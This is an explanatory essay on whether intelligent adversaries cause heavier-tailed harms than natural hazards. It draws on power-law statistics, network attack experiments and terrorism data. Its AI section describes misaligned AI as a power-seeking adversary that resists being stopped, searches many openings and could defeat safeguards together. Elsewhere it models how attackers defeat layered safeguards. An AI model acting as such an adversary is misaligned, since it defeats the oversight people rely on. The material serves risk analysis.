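# Do intelligent adversaries cause heavier-tailed harms than nature? Terrorism, cyberattacks and goal-directed AI

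## What a heavy tail is and what is claimed about adversaries

Passive hazards, such as earthquakes, floods and worn-out valves, do not react to what people do to prevent them. An adversary, such as a terrorist or a hacker, looks for weak points and chooses its actions partly in response to the defences it faces. Some risk analysts infer from this difference that harms from adversaries have heavier tails, meaning that a larger share of the total damage comes from a few extreme events. The same inference appears in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some researchers expect that advanced AI systems could come to pursue their own aims against their developers' wishes. Whether the inference holds depends on the mathematical definition of "heavier".

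### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

Some quantities stay close to their average and others do not. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, contrasts the heights of people with the sizes of towns. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town. An average is a good guide to heights and a poor one to towns. Many kinds of harm behave like towns. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme events are common enough to dominate the total or the average. (Usage varies. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, applies "thick tails" to anything with markedly more extreme values than a bell curve, keeps "fat tails" for the worst cases, and avoids "heavy tails" as ambiguous.)

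The standard model of a heavy tail is the power law. Above some threshold x_min, the chance that an event exceeds size x is

P(X > x) = (x / x_min)^(−a)

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means a heavier tail. Suppose the threshold is 10 deaths and an event exceeds it. If a is 1.4, the chance that the event kills more than 1,000 people, 100 times the threshold, is 100^(−1.4), or about 1 in 630. If a is 0.5, the chance is 1 in 10.

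Many papers instead report the exponent of the probability density, the curve whose area gives probabilities. For a power law, the density falls as x^(−(a+1)), and integrating it from x to infinity gives a probability that falls as x^(−a). So a is the density exponent minus 1, and a reported 2.4 means an a of 1.4. A reader who misses this difference can easily conclude that one data set has a much lighter tail than another when the two are identical.

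The mean is infinite when a is at most 1, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite when a is at most 2. The table applies Newman's formulas to four values of a.

| a | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold | Mean | Variance | Typical growth of the largest event when the record holds ten times as many events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | finite | finite | about 2 times |
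| 1.4 | about 1 in 630 | finite | infinite | about 5 times |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 10 | infinite | infinite | 100 times |

Papers sometimes confuse these boundaries. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) remark in passing that the variance is infinite when the density exponent is below 2, but 2 is the boundary for the mean. The variance is infinite at any exponent of 3 or below, so their own figure for terrorist attacks, 2.4, implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

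An infinite mean, as Newman explains, describes an average that never settles. It can look modest for a long time and then jump when one huge event arrives, so past averages are a poor guide to future ones. Any actual list of events still has a finite average, and deaths cannot exceed the number of people alive. Even when the mean is finite, a few events can account for much of the total harm. When a is 1.4, the largest 1% of events account for about 27% of all the harm, compared with less than 5% when a is 3.

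### Why the exponent is hard to measure

Estimates of a depend most on the rarest events. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the standard error as roughly a divided by the square root of the number of events above the threshold, and advises caution when there are fewer than about 50. With exactly 50 events and an estimate of 1.4, the standard error is 0.2 and the 95% range runs from about 1.0 to 1.8. At the lower end, 1 event in 100 exceeds 100 times the threshold and the mean is infinite. At the upper end, about 1 in 4,000 does and the mean is finite. A record of 50 events therefore cannot settle how common extreme events are or whether the mean is finite.

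Analysts also have to choose the threshold. If they set it too low, they fit a power law to events that do not follow one, and if they set it too high, they discard scarce data. The fitting method matters too. A power law looks like a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, and for a long time analysts usually drew a histogram and measured the slope. Clauset and colleagues tried this on 10,000 artificial values whose true a was 1.5. A line through an ordinary histogram gave an a of about 0.4, with a small error bar that gave no sign of the mistake. They recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable, and it recovered the right answer on the same test.

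A straight line also does not prove a power law, because a lognormal quantity, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, can look nearly the same. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, whose tail falls off much faster. All three samples looked roughly straight, and at that size the formal test could not reject a power law for any of them. The team then examined 24 real data sets that others had proposed as power laws. Seventeen were compatible with a power law, but the team could exclude a lognormal in only one case, the sizes of web downloads. Deaths in wars and in terrorist attacks were compatible with both.

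This matters because the two curves give different probabilities for events far above the threshold. With the parameters from the 100-value experiment, an event of 100 times the threshold has a chance of about 1 in 500 under the lognormal and 1 in 1,000 under the power law. At 10,000 times the threshold, the chance is about 1 in 36 million under the lognormal and 1 in a million under the power law, a 36-fold difference, even though both curves could fit every event recorded so far.

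### Where the claim about adversaries comes from

The modern form of the claim comes largely from insurance. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers wanted models of terrorism like the ones they already used for hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurance Journal (2002) reported in March that John Major of the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter had pointed out a difference: terrorists change their targets and techniques to suit the defences, whereas storms do not change course after someone builds a seawall. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, wrote that human intelligence and intent distinguish terrorism from other catastrophe risks. That September, the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions (RMS) launched a model based on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002) quotes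 the model's creator, the mathematician Gordon Woo, as saying that the traditional approach used for natural catastrophes was "simply not up to the challenge".

Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* gives the fullest early statement of the claim that adversaries make heavy losses more likely. Woo observed that earthquakes do not seek out the weakest building in a region, whereas terrorists with several prize targets may well pick the most vulnerable. The chance of an attack then depends on how much damage it would do, and Woo expected this feedback to increase potential losses. Woo also saw a second feedback in al-Qaeda's preferences. Before 2001 the group had time and money to plan, and it preferred plans that would cause greater losses, so Woo concluded that the distribution of losses was weighted towards heavy ones.

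Woo did not think this held everywhere. Pressure from police and intelligence services makes it harder for a terrorist network to supply and coordinate large attacks and to time simultaneous strikes, which weakens the feedback. Defenders also guard the most attractive targets best, which in Woo's model shifts attacks away from those targets. In the resulting formula, the logarithm of a target's chance of attack falls linearly with its rank. Woo compared this to the Gutenberg-Richter relation, which describes how earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises.

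Woo's later work emphasizes defenders even more. Woo (2013), in *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards*, says terrorists aspire to cause unlimited loss, but argues that counter-terrorism makes the frequency of attacks less volatile than that of natural hazards. Large plots are more likely to fail because more people can leak them. In 2014 the finance magazine CFO reported an RMS estimate that a plot with ten participants had only a 5% chance of escaping detection. If that estimate is right, interdiction, or stopping planned attacks before they happen, would remove the biggest plots first and make the tail thinner.

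### Three things the claim could mean

"Heavier losses" could describe a change in more than one feature of the distribution. Read literally, it means that adversaries make the tail exponent *a* smaller. This requires their advantage over a passive hazard to grow with the size of the harm, so that each doubling of the damage reduces the probability by less than it would for an earthquake. Al-Qaeda before 2001 might be an example, since Woo describes it as drawn to plans in proportion to their destructiveness. Testing this reading requires comparing exponents, which is difficult.

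Adversaries might instead raise the chance of very large harms without changing a, and a comparison of exponents alone would miss this. Suppose attackers choose targets so well that every event does ten times the damage it would otherwise have done. The chance of exceeding any high level of harm rises by a factor of 10^a, or about 25 when a is 1.4, but a stays the same. Search has a similar effect. Suppose an attacker examines n options, where n is the attacker's search breadth, and carries out the worst. If the harms follow a power law, the chance of exceeding a given size far out in the tail is about n times what it is for a single random option, and a is again unchanged. With 100 options and an a of 1.4, the chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold where the power law starts rises from 1 in 630 to about 1 in 7.

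An adversary can also make failures coincide. Suppose a plant has three safeguards and each fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, all three are down together 1 time in a million. An adversary who learns how to disable all three at once can bring that figure much closer to 1 in 100, even though no safeguard is less reliable against ordinary faults. Passive hazards can also cause simultaneous failures, as when an earthquake shakes every building in a city, but an adversary can choose failures that have no physical cause in common.

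These readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two hazards. For example, a passive hazard might have an a of 1.0, while an adversary has an a of 1.4 but passes the threshold 100 times as often. The passive hazard has the heavier tail, so it must become the more likely source of disaster above some size, which here is 100,000 times the threshold. If the threshold is 10 deaths, the adversary is the greater danger for events of up to a million deaths, which covers most of what a planner would prepare for.

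### Why the claim matters for AI

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a, so the case for expecting extreme ones relies on analogy. Critics object that arguments from fat tails would condemn every new technology, and history gives them some support. People have developed many technologies, and according to the blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, none has yet caused a catastrophe that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade. Anyone who thinks AI is different therefore has to explain why, and one common explanation is adversarial behaviour.

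The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives that answer in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage may be terrible but it "remains passive". A capable AI agent with bad objectives would work to gain and keep power over people who were trying to stop it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) draws a similar distinction in classifying risks. In misuse the adversary is the user, and in misalignment it is the AI system, because the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes involve no adversary, and the paper relies on standard safety engineering to address them.

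Carlsmith's argument is mainly about what stops a harm once it has started. People can notice and contain a system that does not resist, and its existing power limits what it can do in the meantime. This argument does not imply any particular value of a. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could search through far more openings than a human attacker, which could make large losses more likely without changing a. It could also run as many copies acting at once, and the worry would then be that safeguards fail together.

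## A network damaged at random and a network attacked on purpose

Network researchers can compare accident with attack directly by damaging the same network twice, once at random and once by choosing the targets. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They built two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. In the other, each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few heavily connected hubs and left most nodes with few links. The number of links per node in this second network follows a power law with an a of 2, and physicists call such a network scale-free.

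The team removed nodes either at random, to imitate breakdowns, or from most to least connected, to imitate an informed attacker. They tracked the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest connected piece. Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the average path length unchanged, while removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the evenly linked network, the results of the two methods did not differ substantially.

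They then repeated the test on maps of two real networks, the Internet and the web. The Internet map had 6,209 nodes, each an "autonomous system", or network run by a separate organisation. The web map covered a sample of 325,729 pages. Removing 2.5% of the Internet's nodes at random did not change path length, but removing the same number of hubs, about 155, more than tripled it. The table gives the share of nodes the team had to remove before each network broke into small fragments.

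| Network | Removal at random | Most connected nodes first |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly linked model | 28% | 28% |
| Scale-free model | about 75% | 18% |
| Internet (autonomous systems) | held together at high rates | 3% |
| Web sample | held together at high rates | 6.7% |

*Nature* printed an *Erratum* (2001) to the paper, but Albert and Barabási's later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, repeats the thresholds for the Internet and the web. In networks like the one in the table's first row, all nodes are about equally important, so an attacker has no especially damaging target and does little more harm than random failures would.

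### Traffic, detours and backup power

The experiment counted connections, but people build networks to carry traffic or electricity. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, showed how much this matters by comparing networks whose nodes had identical numbers of links. In one version the hubs sat at the centre. They quickly became bottlenecks, so the network carried less than 1% as much traffic as a version with hubs at the edge, and it collapsed when the team deleted them. In the edge version, which the team modelled on an American academic network, losing a hub cut off only some local users with slow connections. The Internet's real routers look much more like the edge version, and traffic finds its way around a dead router. (The criticism is about routers. Albert and colleagues had tested a map of whole organisations' networks, which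 is a different layer of the Internet.)

Doyle and colleagues argued that the Internet copes well when parts stop working but remains vulnerable to parts that keep working and misuse its protocols, as happens with worms, viruses and denial-of-service attacks. An attacker would therefore do better to hijack machines than to destroy them, and ordinary wear and tear very rarely makes machines misuse protocols in this way.

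Electricity grids show a clearer gap between accident and attack. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) simulated 40 areas of the eastern North American grid. In their model, power reroutes according to physical laws and overloaded lines switch off in turn. Disabling the ten nodes that carried the most power blacked out 72% of the load on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least.

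However, the wiring diagram alone predicted the size of blackouts poorly. Many failures that cut off less than 10% of the connections to generators still caused very large blackouts. Attacking the nodes with the most links reduced connectivity the most, but attacking the nodes carrying the most power caused the largest blackouts. *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) reports a similar difference between connectivity and cascading failures on a 118-node test grid. Removing 35% of the lines left the largest connected piece at 36% of its original size when the most central lines were removed first and 69% when lines were removed at random, yet the severity of cascading failures depended only weakly on the grid's structure.

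Even with a perfect map of a network, an attacker can't easily find the best set of nodes to remove. An exhaustive search would have to test about 10^15 combinations in a network of just 50 nodes, according to *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025). Attackers have to use shortcuts, and no shortcut works best on every network. For example, removing the biggest hubs first can miss nodes that have few links but connect separate regions.

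Backups also change who suffers from an attack. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, mapped the 984 electricity substations that probably feed Europe's Internet exchange points, where networks swap traffic. They counted each exchange once for every building it operates from. Half of these exchange sites lose grid power after 159 substations (16%) fail if the substations that supply the most buildings fail first, compared with 780 (79%) if the failures are random. But a building that loses grid power stays online until its batteries and generators run out, and the industry standard requires 12 hours of fuel. If every building held exactly that much, a ten-hour blackout would take none of them offline, whether a saboteur or a storm caused it, but the Iberian blackout of April 2025 lasted 16 hours in Spain.

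The worst targets also depend on how the damage spreads. When Shreedhar and colleagues disabled the 5% of substations most central to the grid, only 0.1% of exchange sites lost power directly. Once the grid split into disconnected islands, between 9% and 52% of the sites lost power, depending on which islands could balance their own supply and demand. Only 5 of the 159 most widely shared substations were in that central group, so an attacker who was wrong about how the damage would spread would have picked almost entirely different targets.

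### What choosing the worst point does to the tail

A simple probability example shows how much an attacker can gain by choosing where to strike. Suppose a system has 100 points and each independently has a 1% chance of being catastrophically weak. A random strike hits a weak point 1% of the time. A fully informed attacker succeeds whenever at least one weak point exists, which happens 63% of the time (1 − 0.99^100). In the other 37% of cases, the information is useless because there is no weak point to find. An attacker who can inspect only 10 points finds a weak one about 10% of the time.

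The 63% also depends on the points being independent. If all 100 share one design, so that either all are weak or none is, the informed attacker's chance drops back to 1%, but any flaw in that design exposes every point at once.

The same reasoning shows why examining n options makes extreme damage about n times as likely. If X is the damage from one random option, the worst of n independent options exceeds x with probability

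P(worst of n > x) = 1 − [1 − P(X > x)]^n ≈ n · P(X > x)

The approximation holds far out in the tail, where n · P(X > x) is small. For a power law, the right-hand side is n · (x / x_min)^(−a), which is the original power law with the same a and the threshold x_min multiplied by n^(1/a). With 100 options and an a of 1.4, choosing the worst has the same effect on the tail as making every event about 27 times larger.

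There is an exception when n itself varies enormously from one attacker to the next. Suppose the chance that an attacker can examine at least n options falls as n^(−b), so that search breadth has its own tail exponent b. The worst of n options is typically about n^(1/a) times the threshold. Causing damage of x times the threshold therefore takes roughly x^a options, and the chance that an attacker has that many is about

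(x^a)^(−b) = x^(−ab)

If b is below 1, the damage has a tail exponent of a·b, which is smaller than a, so the tail is heavier. If b is above 1, the average search breadth is finite, so the far tail is that average multiplied by P(X > x), and the exponent remains a.

The table compares the three cases when a is 1.4. In the last column, b is 0.5, so half of all attackers examine no more than three options and 1 in 1,000 examines at least a million.

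| Damage exceeds | One random option | Worst of 100 options | Worst of n, with b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times the threshold | 1 in 630 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 15 |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 71 |
| 10,000 times | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 360 |

Far out in the tail, each tenfold increase in damage makes an event about 25 times rarer in the first two cases but only 5 times rarer in the last, where the exponent has fallen to 0.7. The unequal attackers are less likely than the steady searchers to cause damage 100 times the threshold, because most of them barely search. They are about 11 times more likely to cause damage 10,000 times the threshold.

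How often the exception applies is an empirical question. Terrorists' planning time might vary this widely, and so might the computing power behind an AI's search, but any cap on the number of options an attacker can examine limits the effect. If nobody can examine more than a million options, the exponent returns to 1.4 for damage beyond roughly 20,000 times the threshold. Both derivations also assume that the attacker can tell which option is worst. An attacker who ranks substations by the wiring diagram, when the damage depends on power flows, is in effect choosing among far fewer options.

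An attacker can also hit many targets instead of picking the best one. In *Tails of random sums of a heavy-tailed number of light-tailed terms*, Robert and Segers prove that if the number of victims has a heavier tail than the harm to each victim, the number of victims determines the tail of the total harm. A computer worm that does modest damage to each machine can therefore cause heavy-tailed losses, and so can an epidemic, which has no intent behind it.

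### Defeating several safeguards

If three independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, an accident that requires all three to fail at once has a one-in-a-million chance. An attacker may be able to defeat the safeguards one at a time, without having to start over after a failed attempt. If each attempt on a safeguard works 1% of the time, getting through all three takes an average of 300 attempts rather than a million. An attacker who can make up to 100 attempts on each safeguard gets through all three about 25% of the time, and one who can make up to 300 on each succeeds 86% of the time.

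This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting the defenders, who then end the attack. The chance of beating one safeguard before that happens is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99d), and the chance of beating all three is the cube of that.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack (d) | Chance that the attacker defeats all three safeguards |
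|---|---|
| 0 | certain, given enough time |
| 1% | 1 in 8 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% | 1 in 130,000 |
| 100% | 1 in a million |

The attacker's chance of success falls back to one in a million only if a single failed attempt always ends the attack. Raising d from 10% to 50% cuts that chance a hundredfold without making any of the three safeguards harder to beat. An engineer who knows only how often each safeguard fails in ordinary use cannot tell which row applies.

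Repeated attempts help only if each has an independent chance of success, as when a guard is inattentive 1% of the time. If the 1% instead means that 1 lock in 100 has a permanent flaw, retrying a sound lock doesn't help. The attacker then has to look for a site where all three safeguards are flawed, which is the kind of search problem described above.

Backup power feeds protect Europe's exchange points more against random failures than against a targeted attack. Shreedhar and colleagues assumed that three substations could feed each building, and that the building loses grid power only when all three fail. Random failures then had to reach 79% of substations before half the exchange sites lost power, as the product rule predicts, since 0.79 cubed is about one half. With a single feeder per building, the figure was 51%, so the two extra feeders raised the threshold by 28 percentage points.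 Against an attacker who takes out the most widely shared substations first, they raised it only from 12.5% to 16%, because neighbouring buildings share the same feeders. The exact figures are uncertain. Operators do not publish which substations feed which buildings, so the team inferred the links from distance. The 16% also rose to between 21% and 28% when the team broke ties between equally shared substations at random.

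### Heavy tails without an adversary

Losses can have a heavy tail even when nobody is trying to cause them. Carlson and Doyle showed this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with a model of a forest on a grid. Sparks land more often in some places than in others, following a pattern based on the thin tail of a bell curve. A forester who knows the pattern arranges trees and firebreaks to maximize the average amount of timber that survives. The best layout has many firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken stands where they are rare. Most fires are therefore small, a few are enormous, and their sizes follow a power law, although the distribution of sparks does not. Carlson and Doyle argue that engineered systems such as power grids and computer networks similarly withstand the shocks their designers expected but are fragile to others.

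The exponent is less certain than the power law. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, derived an a of 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a two-dimensional forest that gives 0.5, which matched data on 4,284 fires on US Fish and Wildlife Service land. But when Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the forest model exactly, they got 1 + 1/d, or 1.5. The two derivations agree on how large each stand of trees should be for a given local chance of sparks, but differ in how they get from those stands to a distribution of fire sizes. The average fire size is infinite if a is 0.5 and finite if it is 1.5. Doyle and Carlson also acknowledge that recent fires have much the same exponents as historical fires without human intervention, which makes it doubtful that deliberate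 design explains the match.

Still, accidents in carefully designed systems do have heavy tails. *Not Normal*, a study of errors in scientific measurement, collects values of a from other research: 1.5 to 2 for the size of power-grid failures, 0.6 to 1.3 for spacecraft failures and about 0.7 for the severity of nuclear accidents. Clauset and Woodard's figure for deaths in terrorist attacks corresponds to an a of 1.4. These quantities differ too much for a strict comparison, but a heavy tail in a record of losses is not evidence that an adversary was involved.

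But an adversary can make such a system much more dangerous. Carlson and Doyle found that if sparks land evenly across a forest designed for sparks that follow a bell curve, large fires become more common than small ones, because sparks then hit the big stands in proportion to their area. An arsonist could do more damage by lighting the largest stand every time. That fire would also happen naturally, but very rarely, which is why the forester left the stand unprotected.

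Designers can limit this without losing much yield, at least in the model. Newman and colleagues made the forester averse to very large losses. On a 128-by-128 grid, the average yield fell from 90.4% to 88.8% under one of the stronger settings they tried, and fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared. They warn that the sacrifice could be larger in other systems. They also expect the cautious layout to hold up better when sparks land in unexpected places, because its largest stands are smaller. By the same logic, an arsonist could burn less of it.

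## Terrorist attacks since 1968

Terrorist attacks provide the longest detailed record of harm by people who choose their targets. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a public database that held 28,445 attacks in 187 countries by June 2006. It analyses the 10,878 that killed or injured someone, because databases are less likely to miss those. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so 11 September 2001 counts as three attacks. The largest, in New York, killed 2,749 people.

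### How the sizes of attacks are distributed

Most fatal attacks kill few people, and the average is 4.35 deaths. From 12 deaths upwards, the death tolls follow a power law with a density exponent of 2.38, so a is about 1.4. This tail is thinner than the one the same team reports for wars, where a is 0.8. Clauset and Young first reported the power law for terrorist attacks in 2005, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*.

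The 2007 paper also rejected a lognormal distribution, but later tests by Clauset and Woodard and others could not rule it out.

The exponent varies by place and weapon. The table's figures are for deaths and injuries combined, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.4 for deaths alone.

| Attacks | Attacks above the threshold | a |
|---|---|---|
| All | 478 | 1.5 |
| In industrialized (OECD) countries | 158 | 1.0 |
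| In other countries | 438 | 1.5 |
| With explosives | 412 | 1.5 |
| With firearms | 744 | 1.4 |
| With knives | 52 | 1.6 |
| With fire | 85 | 0.9 |
| With chemical or biological agents | 19 | 0.5 |

The last row is based on 19 attacks. Clauset and colleagues consider the casualty figure for the largest of them, the sarin attack in Tokyo, too high. The gap between industrialized and other countries is better supported. Industrialized countries had fewer attacks (11% of the total), but a larger share of them were very severe. Clauset and colleagues suggest industrial technology may make severe attacks possible, or attackers may have political reasons to strike these countries harder.

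Gaps in the database may also affect a. Measured in two-year windows, a stayed near 1.0 for the first thirty years, then rose to about 1.5 after 1998, when the database began to cover many more domestic attacks. The team suspects that the missing domestic attacks had made the earlier tail look heavier than it was. A change in record-keeping can therefore shift a by as much as it differs between rich and poor countries.

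Country characteristics explain little about how deadly an attack is. The team took a standard statistical model that uses inputs such as income, democratic participation and past incidents to predict how often countries suffer attacks, and refitted it to the number of deaths per deadly attack. Its largest prediction for any attack was under 10 deaths, which would have given planners no reason to prepare for one that killed thousands.

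The size of the attacking group does not explain severity either. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) followed nearly 400 groups from 1968 to 2008. As groups gained members and experience, they attacked more often, but their attacks did not become deadlier, and a very large attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a large one. Growth therefore raises the chance of a catastrophe without changing *a*. A group that attacks ten times as often is about ten times as likely to carry out a very large attack in a given year, as long as the probability is small.

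### The chance of another 11 September

Clauset and Woodard asked how surprising the New York attack was, given the other attacks on record. They used 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the New York attack before fitting any curves, which left a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, with about 500 deaths, as the largest. They then drew thousands of random resamples from the remaining attacks, fitted three types of curve to each, and averaged the estimated chances of at least one attack as deadly as New York's (2,749 deaths). The average was 11% for the lognormal, 19% for the stretched exponential, and 30% for the power law, or 35% when they also re-estimated the power law's threshold each time.

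A rough calculation gives a similar answer. With a threshold of 10 deaths and a = 1.4, about 1 in 2,600 attacks that kill at least 10 people should reach 2,749 deaths. In the last ten years of the record, about 8% of deadly attacks killed at least 10 people. If that share held throughout the record, there were about 1,100 such attacks, and the chance that at least one would reach 2,749 deaths was about a third. So the attack was unlikely, but it fits the same distribution as the smaller ones.

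The 35% estimate has a wide 90% interval, from 18% to 67%. International attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, made up just 12% of the data. Analyzed on their own, they had an a of only 0.93, and the estimated chance was 48%.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of an attack on this scale between 2012 and 2021, for three possible levels of terrorism.

| Deadly attacks per year | Lognormal | Stretched exponential | Power law |
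|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

No attack in those ten years killed as many as 2,749 people. The middle row is probably the fairest test of the forecast, because the dataset behind the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index* holds over 66,000 incidents since 2007, or roughly 3,500 a year, and some of those killed nobody. In that row, the chance of a decade without an attack that large was 81% under the lognormal and 54% under the power law, so the absence of one favours the lognormal by odds of only 1.5 to 1. If there were actually closer to 10,000 deadly attacks a year, the odds rise to about 6 to 1.

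Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, doubted that a single fixed distribution could describe terrorism, because terrorists adapt. They took the deadliest day in each half-year from 1968 to 2006 and fitted extreme-value distributions, which describe the largest values in batches of data. The death toll on those days had grown by an average of 6.8% a year. They counted 5 attacks with more than 100 deaths in the 1980s, 11 in the 1990s and 17 between 2000 and 2006. They concluded that a credible worst case was 5,000 to 10,000 deaths in a day and that the danger was rising.

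Their results also show how uncertain estimates from this record are. The shape parameter of an extreme-value distribution equals 1/a when it is positive, and most of their fits to the raw death counts imply an a between 0.7 and 1.0. When they fitted the logarithms of the same counts, the parameter turned negative, which implies an upper limit on deaths. Their estimates of the yearly risk of a day with 1,000 deaths therefore ranged from about zero to 24%.

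The upward trend is hard to see in recent figures. According to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*, the deadliest attack of 2023, Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October, killed over 1,100 people. The deadliest of 2024 killed 237, and the deadliest of 2025 killed 120. Five attacks killed more than 100 people in 2024 and one did in 2025, which is close to the average rate between 2000 and 2006.

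But the fall from 1,100 to 120 is weak evidence of a decline. If a is 1.4 and the number of attacks stays constant, the yearly maximum is about nine times as large in a one-in-ten bad year as in a one-in-ten good year. The last three years span about the same range, so they could easily have come from an unchanging distribution.

### Planning time and the risk of discovery

To explain the power law, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch proposed that the longer plotters plan an attack, the more damage they can do, but the more likely the police are to stop them.

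Suppose the potential death toll grows at a rate g, so that after t months of planning it is

x = x_0 · e^(gt)

Suppose also that plots are equally likely to aim for any length of planning, and that in each month a plot faces the same risk r of arrest or collapse. The chance that a plot survives for t months is e^(−rt), so among the attacks that go ahead, the share with more than t months of planning is also e^(−rt). An attack exceeds x deaths if its planning lasted longer than ln(x/x_0)/g months. Substituting this for t gives

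P(X > x) = e^(−r · ln(x/x_0)/g) = (x/x_0)^(−r/g)

This is a power law with **a = r/g**. (The paper's printed formula matches this only if its two letters trade places, since as defined in the text they would make better policing produce a heavier tail.)

If g is 0.10 a month and r is 0.14, a is 1.4, close to the observed figure. A hundredfold increase in deaths takes 46 months of planning, and about 1 plot in 630 survives that long. If the police become half as effective, r falls to 0.07 and a to 0.7. About 1 plot in 25 then survives for 46 months, and the mean number of deaths is infinite unless something else limits the damage. The team expects the choice of weapon, the target or the available resources to limit it.

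A plotter's best strategy also changes when r falls below g. If failed plots count as zero deaths, a plot with t months of planning has an expected death toll proportional to e^((g−r)t). When r is 0.14, each extra month of planning lowers this toll by about 4%, so a plotter trying to maximize expected deaths would do best to attack at once. When r is 0.07, each extra month raises it by about 3%, so the same plotter would do better to wait. The model leaves this choice out. If plotters did respond to weaker policing by planning for longer, the tail would be even heavier.

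The weakest assumption is that damage grows exponentially with planning. The team justifies it by supposing that a well-developed plan is easier to improve than a hasty one, but supports this only with examples. Planning for the attacks of 11 September 2001 appears to have begun in 1996, whereas the men who tried to copy the London bombings of 7 July 2005 had two weeks, and none of their main charges exploded. If each month of planning added a fixed number of deaths instead of a fixed percentage, the same derivation would give an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail.

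### Groups that merge and break up

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed a different mechanism that doesn't involve planning. In their model, terrorist cells merge and occasionally break up into individuals, and a cell kills people in proportion to its size. *Common ecology quantifies human insurgency* (Bohorquez, Gourley and Dixon, 2009) applied this idea to insurgencies.

Clauset and Wiegel (2009), in *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, worked out the mathematics for a whole family of such models. Let n_k be the number of cells with k members, and let two cells merge at a rate proportional to the product of their sizes raised to a power m. If w_k stands for k^m · n_k, the numbers stay steady when

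½ · Σ w_i · w_j (over all i + j = k) = w_k · Σ w_j (over all j)

The left side counts the mergers that create a cell of size k, and the right side counts the mergers that absorb a cell of size k into a larger one. For large cells, the solution is w_k ∝ k^(−3/2), so n_k ∝ k^(−(m + 3/2)). Deaths are proportional to cell size, so the tail exponent is a = m + ½. The natural choice is m = 1, because the number of possible friendships between two cells is the product of their sizes. This gives a = 1.5, which is within the margin of error of the observed 1.4.

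The equation omits break-ups because, when there are many potential members, they remove large cells much less often than mergers do. The value of a therefore does not depend on how cells break up or who breaks them up. Clauset and Wiegel infer that arresting cells may have little effect on the severity of attacks in the long run, and that governments might do better to prevent cells from joining forces. In the planning-time model, by contrast, more arrests raise r and thin the tail directly.

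The merging-groups and planning-time models both fit the worldwide exponent, so it can't distinguish between them. The best support for merging groups is that exponents from different conflicts cluster around the predicted value. Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018), in *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, fitted power laws to violent events in 273 armed conflicts and found a median a of 1.5. Exponents for 60 individual terrorist groups clustered around the same value. The planning-time model can produce any exponent, so it would need a reason for r/g to be similar everywhere. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch suggest a possible reason, which is that states and terrorists may evolve roughly equal capabilities, with a slight advantage for the state.

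The clustering is loose, however. The middle 95% of the conflicts had an a between 0.6 and 3.0. Spagat and colleagues included conflicts with as few as 30 events, and sampling error alone would scatter the estimates widely at that size. They also showed that power-law forecasts beat lognormal ones, but the forecasts were of the ratio of events that killed at least 10 people to events that killed at least 15. The comparison does not test either curve at a thousand deaths.

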